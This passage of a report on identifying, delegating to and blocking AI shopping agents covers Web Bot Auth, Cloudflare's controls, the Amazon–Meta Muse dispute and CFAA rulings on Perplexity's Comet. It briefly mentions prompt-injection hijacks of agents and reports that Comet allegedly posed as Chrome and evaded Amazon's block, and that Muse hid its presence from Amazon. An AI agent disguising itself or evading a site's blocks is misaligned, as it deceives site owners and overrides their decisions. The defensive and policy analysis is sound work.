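*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that an agent's developer also publish a card, a short file with more information about the agent. It can include a contact address, the purpose of the visits, the expected number of requests, the robots.txt directives the agent follows and whether a user triggers the visits. OpenAI could use a card to declare that users trigger ChatGPT-User and that this agent may ignore Disallow lines, and a shop's software could act on that without anyone reading OpenAI's documentation. But developers write their own cards and can leave out almost any field. A card also describes the agent in general, so the shop can't use it to find out what the current user has asked for.

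For that, the shop needs something from the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a signed credential that a user issues to an agent. It identifies the agent, contains information about the user, and specifies what the agent may do and within what limits. In the kettle case, it might allow one purchase of up to $50 at this shop, today only. If a malicious page then tricked the agent into ordering a $200 coffee machine, the shop's server could refuse the order because it exceeded the limit, whether or not the AI model noticed the trick.

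A website can already learn part of this through OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to an account without giving it their password. The app receives a token, a string of characters that it shows with each request. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) argues that agents typically use the person's own token, so everything the agent does is logged as the person's action, including anything it does because a web page hijacked it. An OAuth extension published in January 2020 allows a token to name both the person who delegated the task and the program doing it. According to Darinor, most agent software doesn't use it.

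The shop would have to accept such tokens, which gives it another chance to refuse. But if it offers customers no way to delegate, they may give agents their passwords instead, and the shop will then know less about who is acting. Alan Karp, who has long worked on this kind of security design, calls blocking delegation a recognized design mistake in the title of an essay (Karp, *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, 2026).

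Delegation is harder to verify when one agent passes part of a task to another. Meunier and Major give an example in which a user's agent works through a remote browser run by another company, and both sign the request. The browser company's signature shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the company to act for it, let alone that the user did. Their draft leaves delegation to later work.

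### Payment networks and the Cloudflare proposal

Payment networks have done the most to make signatures useful to shops. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth. A shopping agent registers with the payment network, and a company such as Cloudflare checks the agent's signature when it visits a shop. Cloudflare (2025) announced that American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth. PPC Land's *cloudflare partners with visa and mastercard to secure ai agent shopping* reports that merchants want to know whether an agent is approved, whether it represents a known customer, and what the customer told it to do. Registration with a card network shows that an agent is approved, but a benefits office can't use it to find out who sent an agent to fill in a form.

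Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Becker, 2026) focuses mainly on agents that run on a developer's servers. A site sees the server and not the user, so it can't easily recognize a loyal customer or shut out an abusive one. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the resulting list of problems, which includes disputed orders, abused passwords and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing an ad.

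Becker proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which the relationship between a user and a site, and each side's responsibility for security, should stay the same when an agent comes between them. Sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user as if the user had come directly. This would also oblige the kettle shop to explain why it sells to a customer in person but refuses the same customer's agent. But Becker also wants sites to hold the agent and its operator accountable, "because an Agent can do what no User could", which gives the shop a reason to be stricter with agents.

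The most practical part is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account at an agent service. Suppose 10,000 people use the same service to visit an online shop, and one of them is trying out stolen passwords. The code lets the shop block that account without learning whose it is, so it doesn't have to choose between blocking all 10,000 people and tolerating the attacker. Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that the company has not named the members.

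Becker argues that sites will need these tools because blocking intermediaries "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic", but that majority is still a forecast. Packer puts agents at one visitor in 500, so a shop can still block them and lose very few customers. For now, the better argument for the Hashed User ID is that it spares honest users from blocks they did nothing to cause.

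### Who signs, and who checks

Cloudflare created a category for "signed agents" in August 2025. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, an agent qualifies if end users direct it, its requests carry Web Bot Auth signatures, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare's own remote browser was already signing its requests. The first outside members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

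A rental company's signature identifies the company that runs the browser, but hundreds of developers may be sending agents through it, so the shop still doesn't know which agent is visiting. Lee writes that a service using a rented browser can apply for separate recognition if the service's owner directs the traffic and the service has its own signature.

A site can check signatures itself or leave that to its CDN. Browserbase compares its signature to a passport, "only as useful as the number of trusted partnerships that accept it". Cloudflare checks signatures in its own program and can do so for the card networks, which gives it a central role in verification. According to Amazon, some large agents are missing from these arrangements. It complains that Comet and Meta's Muse don't identify themselves.

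The standard is behind schedule. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* history page, the working group started on 23 October 2025. It was supposed to send its main specifications for final review by the end of April 2026 and a guide to good practice by the end of August, but it adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a group document only on 1 September. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it, and the text may still change. The format of the Signature-Agent header has already changed once, and some deployed agents still send the old format.

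The UN's telecommunications agency announced a group to work on keeping AI agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, 2026). The head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has called for open standards that let a shop verify what a person has authorized an agent to do (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

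### Does the company that checks become the gatekeeper?

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* endorses signed requests but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. A developer has to apply for a place on Cloudflare's list, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and an agent whose traffic goes quiet drops off the list. If shops admit only listed agents, a new agent can't get the traffic it needs to be listed. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest on both sides. It sells filters to websites and, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity*, has since August 2026 offered a wallet and a "stable identity" to agents that developers run on its network.

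The protocol doesn't require Cloudflare's list. Any site can fetch a developer's key and check the signature, and under Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal anyone can publish a registry of agents. The IETF working group's *DRAFT Charter* stated that its design should create no new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. The approved charter is milder and says the group should take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

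However, somebody has to keep track of which signers behave well. A new domain costs a few dollars and a key pair costs nothing, so a valid signature from an unknown domain is little evidence of good behavior. Cloudflare tracks both good and badly behaved bots in a directory called BotBase, and operators that abuse trust lose their verified status (Cloudflare, *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*). A kettle shop won't investigate hundreds of agent developers, so it will use somebody else's list, most likely its CDN's. An open protocol makes competing lists possible, but until they exist the objection largely stands.

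### Small developers and open-source agents

Web Bot Auth is cheaper for small developers than the method it replaces, which identifies agents by their network addresses. To sign requests, a developer needs a domain, a key pair and a file on a web server, which together cost far less than a block of addresses.

Deciding where to keep the private key is more awkward for open-source agents that run on people's own computers. If the project includes one key in its public code, anybody can copy it and the signature proves nothing. If each user generates a key, the signature works, but the key identifies that person at every site their agent visits. Meunier and Major warn against this because sites could use such a key for tracking, and they suggest keys that represent a company or a role. The project could run a server that signs for everyone, but then somebody has to pay for the server, decide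 who may use it and answer for what they do. The agent would then depend on a central operator, which many people choose open-source software to avoid.

A commercial browser agent on the user's device can more easily sign its requests without keeping the private key there. Its model usually runs on the developer's machines anyway, and those machines could supply the signatures. So when such an agent doesn't sign, the reason is more likely to be a business decision than a technical obstacle.

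### Tracking and unequal treatment

A signature can also work against the user. Meunier and Major list showing different content to bots among the uses of their protocol. For a shop, this could mean a plain page that an agent reads quickly, or a page without the discount that human visitors see. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) sees the benefit of letting services adapt to agents but points out that an agent that compares prices and skips the ads threatens some business models. Some people use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and a shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself blocks these people too.

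Flanagan's main worry is tracking. Someone who sees a log of visits to airline sites can tell that a person wants to fly. An agent's instructions might also reveal that this person has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If agents carry identifiers that stay the same from site to site, companies could combine such details into a profile. For example, if an agent service sent every shop the same Hashed User ID for a user, the shops could compare their records. If it sent each shop a different one, they couldn't use it to match their records, but each could still block an abuser.

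Flanagan also points out that an agent can prove it has permission to do something without revealing who gave it. With an anonymous credential, an issuer vouches for a user, and the user's software can later prove this to a site without the issuer or the site being able to connect the two events. Cloudflare describes how a site could use such credentials to limit or block one abusive user without identifying anybody, though the IETF's work on them is at an early stage. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a related system called PACT. Cloudflare acknowledges that even with anonymous systems, "what gets proven can expand" once sites can demand a proof (quoted in PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*). For example, a site that now asks for proof of good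 behavior might later ask for proof of an account with a particular company.

The severity of the tracking problem depends on what the agent is doing. When it logs in to buy the kettle, the shop already knows the customer, so naming the customer in a delegation token reveals little new. When the agent is only comparing kettles at ten shops, none of them needs to know whom it works for. Under a sensible rule, sites would therefore ask for proof of delegation at the login page and ask nothing about the user before that.

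### Why would an agent identify itself?

All of these proposals rely on developers choosing to sign their agents' requests. A developer that cares only about access will sign if signing makes a site more likely to admit its agent. At present, developers often have reason to doubt that it does, because many sites turn away even programs that openly identify themselves. Lee notes that Cloudflare's own remote browser, which signs every request, always gets a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is certainly automated. The signature doesn't raise the score, so a shop that rejects all low-scoring traffic will reject this browser too.

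Sites can change this by raising s, for example by promising to admit any shopping agent that a card network has registered. They can also lower u by putting unsigned visitors through extra tests, which works reasonably well on agents in data centers because their addresses already look suspicious. For an agent on the user's own device, u is roughly the chance that a site admits an ordinary person, and a shop can't lower it much without annoying its human customers. If access were the only reason to sign, only the agents in data centers would end up signing.

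Loosemore advises that a service should check the signature and the user's permission when an agent presents them. For any consequential action, it should also set a spending cap, ask the person for a fresh confirmation, and provide a receipt and a way to undo the result. The kettle shop could apply these safeguards to every order without knowing whether a person or a program had filled the basket. A code sent to the customer's phone would usually bring the customer back into the decision, unless the agent can also read the customer's messages.

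## Who decides in practice which agents are blocked?

When a website blocks an agent, the site's owner may have made that decision. The block may also come from a security product that misidentified the agent as a scraper, or from a setting that the site's content delivery network chose for new customers. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security, mistaken detection and manual blocking as the causes. The user may see the same error page in each case and be unable to tell who decided.

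### How a site turns an agent away

The simplest method is to refuse every request whose User-Agent header contains a name on a list. Unlike a line in robots.txt, this doesn't depend on the program's cooperation. Amazon has used both methods. In July 2025 The Information reported that Amazon's robots.txt disallowed Project Mariner, Google's experimental browser agent, and that Amazon had added bots from Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year (quoted in Mobile Dev Memo's *Agentic commerce is a mirage*). eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes an update that covered ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot. After that, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*, ChatGPT could no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews. eMarketer also reported that Amazon had stricter measures on its servers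 to detect and reject AI programs.

When a visitor doesn't identify itself, the site or its CDN estimates how likely it is to be a program. It can calculate a score from the history of the network address, the speed of the requests and the way the pointer moves. The site then admits visitors that seem human, refuses those that seem automated, and gives those in between a test, such as a puzzle or a script that runs unseen in the browser.

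If the visitor has logged in, the shop can also display a warning, ask for the password again or suspend the account. These measures affect the customer, who may lose an order history or store credit, more than the agent's developer, who loses one user's access to one shop.

### How often the filters are wrong

Public error rates for these filters are hard to find. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, which announced Cloudflare's new controls for AI agents in July 2026, gives none. Even a small error rate matters, because agents are rare. Microsoft Clarity's November count had one agent session for every 1,100 human ones. At that ratio, a filter that caught every agent but wrongly stopped 1% of human sessions would stop 11 human sessions for each agent session.

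Most people can pass a challenge in a few seconds, but a visual puzzle can shut out a blind person. A filter that scores behavior is also more likely to mistake people who use a screen reader and a keyboard for bots, because they may never move a pointer and some assistive software fills in forms automatically. It is unclear how often this happens.

Filters also stop agents that a site has agreed to admit. Walmart has a partnership with Meta, but ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, lists Walmart among the sites where tests to check that visitors are human have stopped agents. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects that if sites block more agents, people could face more of these tests too.

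### Which agents merchants admit

The merchant-side benchmark by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues measured what happens to agents that identify themselves. It used the simple program and the automated browser described earlier, which gave their names and never solved a challenge or tried again under another identity. It also used a person's own browser, which sent an ordinary browser's header. An AI assistant operated this browser while the person approved each step.

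On 30 September 2026 the researchers sent these two programs to the home pages of 555 merchant sites:

| Result at the home page | Simple program | Automated browser |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 418 | 423 |
| Challenged or refused | 87 | 108 |
| Page with almost no text | 24 | 0 |
| No response | 22 | 20 |
| Disallowed by robots.txt | 4 | 4 |

Both programs could read the home page at 391 sites, or about 70%. The results depended heavily on the industry. Neither program could read the page at 8% of sports, venue and lodging sites, much lower than the shares reported earlier for retailers and travel companies.

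Only four sites disallowed the programs in robots.txt, but about a hundred challenged or refused them. Most of these sites therefore had a filter that turned away programs their own published rules permitted. Sixty-three sites refused even the request for robots.txt.

Some of the refusals look accidental. Twenty-five sites served the simple program and turned away the automated browser, while ten did the reverse, and it's hard to think of a policy on AI agents that would explain either. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a file meant to help AI programs use a site, but neither program could read their home pages. The researchers could identify a bot-management service at 91 of the 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one of the programs. One company's service was involved at 61 sites, about half of the 119.

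The researchers also examined four large merchants in detail, using the supervised browser where the other two failed. An airline, a resort and a hotel refused to serve their offer pages to the programs that gave their names, but the supervised browser could read all three sites. This doesn't establish that the merchants refused the programs for identifying themselves, because the supervised sessions differed in other ways too, and the larger survey included no program that hid its identity for comparison. The programs also had no signatures and had not registered with any bot-management service. The researchers suggest repeating the survey with a signed identity to show how much more access an agent gets in practice by using Web Bot Auth.

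Access didn't guarantee that an agent could complete its task. None of the four merchants published enough to confirm that an offer met the buyer's conditions. At the resort, for example, the nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page didn't mention tax. In the survey of 330 online stores, tax was the most common reason the simple program couldn't work out the full price (137 stores), followed by shipping (41). An AI model that checked 192 of the survey's verdicts on terms such as price and returns agreed with only 62% of them. The automatic rules tended to miss terms that the pages stated, so the stores may be somewhat clearer than these figures suggest.

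### How Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon deliberately blocked Muse, a personal AI agent that can shop, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports more than 730,000 downloads within five days. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant entirely and that Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday, 20 September.

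Customers who had sent Meta's agent Muse to Amazon saw a popup that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also stated that customers had agreed to those conditions. Amazon was therefore reminding customers of their own contract in a dispute over Meta's software.

Amazon's first complaint was that Muse doesn't identify itself, which Amazon's conditions require agents to do. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Amazon couldn't use robots.txt against Muse because there was no name to put in the file. Meta could easily have given Muse a name, but this would probably have made Muse easier to block without gaining it any access, because Amazon's robots.txt already disallowed agents that had names and Amazon wanted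 Muse off the site altogether.

Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", and that whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds a partial contradiction between the companies' accounts, but both could be true, because Meta's statement is about what the AI model can see, while Amazon objects to another company holding its customers' passwords at all.

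Meta runs each user's Muse in its own virtual machine, separate from the rest of Meta's systems, and a second agent called Sentinel reviews sensitive actions such as purchases. But Deutscher reports that Meta could, in theory, access the data inside a user's virtual machine. Meta is testing a version that would make this impossible and plans to release it later in the year.

Amazon also complained that Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history, which it described as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Muse does this when the user asks it to, so Meta hid Muse's presence from Amazon but not from the customer.

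Finally, Amazon argued that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages and show shoppers products without regard to their history. This is hard to reconcile with its objection to Muse reading that history. Personalization also matters to Amazon for other reasons. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, puts Amazon among the retailers that want to keep customers' attention so they can sell it to advertisers and promote add-ons. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue. Its security concerns may still be valid, but this revenue gives Amazon a reason to refuse even an agent that had resolved them.

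Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app lists a restaurant's food in its own store and takes orders from its own customers, whereas Muse, as Amazon describes it, works inside customers' existing Amazon accounts.

### What happened after the Muse block

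Meta didn't respond to several news organizations that asked about the block. According to Neely's summary of an article from The Verge, Meta later argued that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Investors didn't seem to think the block would hurt Muse, since Meta's shares closed more than 11% higher on the Monday after it.

On that Monday, Amazon also filed an amended complaint in its suit against Perplexity. It was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot. By mid-October, The Verge had reported that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct couldn't use Amazon either, as quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company owns Grok, responded that maybe he should start a competitor to Amazon.

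On 10 November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed Amazon among the retailers blocking agents. Meta made agreements with other shops in the meantime, and Muse still sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted in October.

### Other companies that block agents

Several large companies confirmed or appeared to impose blocks of their own that autumn, as Slashdot and Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, report:

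| Company | Reported | What it blocks | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | October 2026 | Agents that don't pay | They must join its data licensing program |
| Delta Air Lines | October 2026 | Booking tickets for users | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | October 2026 | Access to customer accounts | Security |
| eBay | November 2026 | Some browsing by Muse | None given for Muse |

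Users also reported that their agents had stopped working at Cars.com and Amtrak, but neither company is known to have chosen to block them. An eBay customer had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches before the agent lost access. eBay's user agreement already prohibited agents that place orders without human review, but Muse had only been browsing. When journalists tried to reproduce the problem, Muse sometimes directed them to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings. eBay later said it permits AI search and some agent-assisted browsing but blocks unauthorized scraping. It didn't say which of these Muse had been doing.

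The banks have a better case than eBay for a broad block, since an agent hijacked by a malicious page could move a customer's money. Some shops also have to protect other customers. At The RealReal, which sells secondhand designer goods, The Verge found that Muse could keep an item on hold by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. The shop may have only one of an item, so nobody else could buy it while it was on hold. The RealReal updated its bot system after the report. A limit on how long an item may stay in a cart would have addressed the problem for both people and agents.

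### Cloudflare's three categories

A company like Amazon can write its own rules and enforce them. Most sites rely on somebody else's, often Cloudflare's. In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced a single control for blocking AI bots with three categories. Lee and Becker define them by what the program does:

- **Search:** collecting or indexing pages in order to answer questions about them later.
- **Agent:** acting for a person, usually in real time. This includes fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and browser agents such as Claude or Gemini operating Chrome.
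- **Training:** taking content to train or fine-tune a model.

For each category of bot, Cloudflare lets a site block the bots everywhere, block them only on pages with ads, or allow them. Customers on the free plan also get these controls. Cloudflare automatically detects which pages display ads, and each block covers both verified and unverified bots that it assigns to the category. A separate database for its larger customers has an additional category for checkout by agents.

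Cloudflare's new defaults, which took effect on 15 September 2026, block Agent and Training bots on pages with ads and allow Search bots everywhere. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* limits these defaults to domains that join from that date, although The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026) describes them as applying to pages with ads in general. A kettle shop already on Cloudflare would see no change, and neither would a new one without ads. A new kettle review site funded by ads would block both ChatGPT's fetcher and Anthropic's browser agent unless its owner changed the setting.

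Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page, so on pages with ads "we treat human attention as the end goal". The defaults allow search engines because they send visitors back. This is a sensible guess about what a newspaper wants, but less so for a business that shows a few ads and earns most of its money from orders. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) advises nonprofits to check their donation, membership and checkout pages for unwanted blocking.

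The defaults also weaken an agent's reasons to identify itself. Cloudflare used to let verified bots through by default. Now a verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category, so an agent that has proved who runs it is still blocked by default from pages with ads on new domains. Lee and Becker write that they want a web where honesty "earns you more access, not less", but their own default works against that on these pages. Identifying itself still helps an agent on sites that allow agents, because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default.

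### The change for mixed-purpose crawlers

Cloudflare's original plan would have had a larger effect on search engines. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training, and from 15 September any site that blocked Training would have blocked those crawlers too. Its pages could have disappeared from Google's results. Cloudflare wanted these companies to run separate crawlers so that a site could allow one use and block the other. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had criticized Google for combining them.

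Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a way for sites to refuse training and stay in search results. Cloudflare gives some mixed-purpose crawlers an "Accountable" designation, under a model it shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners seem to have a better choice than the July plan offered them, but they got it because a CDN reached an understanding with three very large companies. A small agent developer has much less bargaining power.

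### Is a default the site owner's decision?

One can reasonably argue that Cloudflare's default is the owner's choice, since the owner hired Cloudflare, can change the setting for free, and may be glad not to have to think about it. A CDN also has to set some default, and admitting agents until told otherwise is one. Defaults can favor agents too. Neely mentions that Google automatically enrolled merchants on Shopify, which hosts online stores, in agent checkout.

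But this argument holds only if owners know about the setting, and there is reason to doubt that most do. Most of the young companies in Mehri and colleagues' survey had no rules for AI programs in robots.txt, though writing one takes a minute. Lee and Becker don't say how many customers change a setting once Cloudflare has chosen it. The twelve merchants that published a file for AI programs, but whose filters kept those programs out, evidently hadn't coordinated the file with the filter. Even Walmart's filters stopped agents that it presumably wanted to let in.

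Cloudflare can also add to an owner's stated wishes after the owner has stopped paying attention. Customers who let it manage their robots.txt had chosen a file that allowed search and refused AI training. In July Cloudflare added a third statement to these files, "use=reference", which means programs may index a page, excerpt it and link to it, but not reproduce it in full. Many owners would probably agree with that, but a developer who reads the file can't tell that Cloudflare added the line.

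The size of Cloudflare's network makes this more important. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's domains "a deterrent with teeth". A developer that disagrees with one shop can send its users to another, but one that Cloudflare distrusts may lose access to much of the web at once. Bot-management companies need some of this power, because a small shop can't fight off password thieves on its own.

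A block is much stronger evidence of an owner's wishes when the owner set it, as Amazon did, than when it came as a CDN default. A default block is still a fair reason for an agent to stop, because the agent can't tell whether the owner chose it. But it is weak evidence that the owner considered the customer's request and refused it. Cloudflare could make its blocks better evidence by asking each site owner who signs up to choose between allowing and blocking agents, with neither option preselected.

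### Negotiated entry

Some site owners would rather set terms for agents than block them, and Shopify has moved in this direction. In 2025, according to eMarketer, it added instructions to its site that bots should not buy things for users. By autumn 2026, it had opened a catalog of a billion listings so that shoppers could have agents buy from it.

An agent that uses an official interface sends the shop's server a structured request for a product or a checkout, and the server answers in the same format, so the agent doesn't have to navigate pages designed for people. The Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol standardize these checkouts. Google's payments protocol adds signed records of what the buyer authorized and requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers. These signed records would give both sides better evidence in a dispute than the agent's own notes.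 De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a Universal Commerce Protocol profile at only 28 of 429 merchant sites, and 21 of those profiles pointed to stores on one hosting platform.

Other agreements are between individual companies. In October 2026 Meta arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, among others. A shop with such an agreement knows whose agent is visiting and can settle in advance who pays for a mistaken order. Practical Ecommerce lists that question among marketplaces' concerns about checkout by AI. Developers of shopping agents object that a marketplace blocks human shoppers when it admits only a few AI partners. A kettle buyer who prefers a small developer's agent has no part in these negotiations and may find that only Meta's agent works. Meta, Walmart, the payment company Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between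 agents and businesses. The standard could help small developers if shops accept any agent that follows it.

A site can also charge for access. Yelp does this through its licensing program, and Neely calls Yelp's rule "a price list, not a principle". In July 2025, Cloudflare launched Pay-Per-Crawl, a marketplace in which a site sets a price for each request. If a crawler hasn't agreed to pay, it receives the error code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. It can then repeat the request with a header that accepts the price, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

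Charging agents for each request suits sites that sell information or advertising, because the fees can replace the income they lose when nobody sees the page. It would make less sense for the kettle shop, which earns its money by selling kettles and wants people to read about them. The cost of an answer also depends on how many requests the agent sends. At one cent per request, a fetcher that sends one request per question costs a cent, while one that sends six, as xAI's typically does, costs six cents. Somebody would have to decide whether the developer or the user pays, and a user who pays would need to see the price before the agent accepts it.

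## Does an agent sent by a customer break computer-access law?

A shop whose filters fail to keep an agent out can ask a court to bar it. In the United States, the shop's most powerful claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute that is also a criminal law. In a case against the agent developer Perplexity, Amazon argued that the CFAA covers an agent that enters a customer's account at the customer's request. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, became the first appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. It ruled for Perplexity, on grounds that may not help other developers.

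### What a site has to prove

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company must show to win a civil claim under the CFAA:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond it.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer".
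5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within one year.

The kettle shop could easily prove the third and fourth elements. A protected computer includes any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every online shop, and an agent that opens a customer's order history obtains information. Loss is harder to prove, because shops tend to count what they spent investigating and blocking the agent, and it is unclear whether that spending qualifies as loss under the law.

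Most of the argument is about the first two elements. When an agent enters a customer's account, a court has to decide who accessed the shop's computer and whether that person needed the shop's permission or only the customer's.

California has a similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), and Amazon sued under both.

### The earlier cases

The best precedent for Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power, a rival social network, had Facebook users' permission to collect their information, import it into its own service and advertise itself through their networks. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored that data on its servers, so the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had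 revoked its permission.

McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, describes the effect of *Power Ventures* this way: "Log-in plus cease-and-desist has almost always been a CFAA violation." He thinks the decision was wrong. He also thinks it fits Comet badly, because Power was building a competing service out of Facebook's data, while a Comet user is still shopping at Amazon.

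*Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, favors a narrower reading. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use, although his department's policy forbade such a search. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who may enter doesn't exceed that authorization by entering for a bad reason. The Court described "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. It left open whether contracts and policies can count as gates or only technical barriers can.

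In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a federal district court considered a browser extension that collected data from Facebook pages. The extension read only what Meta had already sent to the user's computer and did not itself communicate with Meta's servers. The court did not regard that as accessing Meta's computers. An AI agent is harder to classify because it reads the page in the same way but also clicks on links and buttons.

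Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, proposes a test that would reconcile many of these cases. Someone who is given a customer's password is authorized only while acting as the customer's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. Kerr draws on a trespass case in which a man gave an employee the key to his house to feed his pets. The employee later used the key for another purpose, and the court held that this was trespass. Under Kerr's test, an AI agent is authorized when it buys the kettle for the customer, but not when it uses the same login to copy the shop's price list for its developer.

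In a post carried in full by Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr also questions whether a shopping account is a gate at all. The password in *Power Ventures* protected private messages, but many shops have customers open accounts mainly so that the shop can track them. This argument is weaker for Amazon, whose accounts contain addresses, payment details and past orders, than for a shop that requires a login before it calculates shipping.

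### Comet in Amazon's store

Amazon's complaint begins with an earlier Perplexity product, Buy with Pro. Retail Insight Network reports Amazon's allegation that from November 2024 the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed, including some with Prime, Amazon's paid membership.

Comet, by contrast, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent, which the court calls the Assistant. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon says it first detected Comet there in August 2025. Comet's requests did not reveal when the Assistant was active, and according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon alleges that Comet posed as Google Chrome.

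Amazon's engineers found another way to recognize Perplexity's agent, by combining details of its network traffic and browser data into a digital fingerprint, which they then blocked. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that, by Amazon's account, Perplexity released an update that got around the block and Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and sales of extras.

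### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is in progress. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She accepted that the Assistant had the customers' permission, but under *Power Ventures* it also needed Amazon's, which it didn't have. She ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

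McCarthy calls the order "a shockingly poor effort". He complains that the judge never asked whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password, or whether customers have their own interest in delegating their shopping. Perplexity had also argued that after *Van Buren* a company must show technological harm to establish loss, and that the cost of investigating an intruder isn't enough. The judge acknowledged the issue and resolved it for Amazon without explaining why.

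Some of this is unfair to the judge, because a district judge in California has to follow *Power Ventures* whether or not it is a good decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also notes that she considered the case close. But *Power Ventures* is about authorization, and it didn't require her to assume that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon. That assumption turned out to be the weak point in her order.

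The injunction never took effect. Perplexity appealed, and by 17 March two Ninth Circuit judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, had suspended it, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

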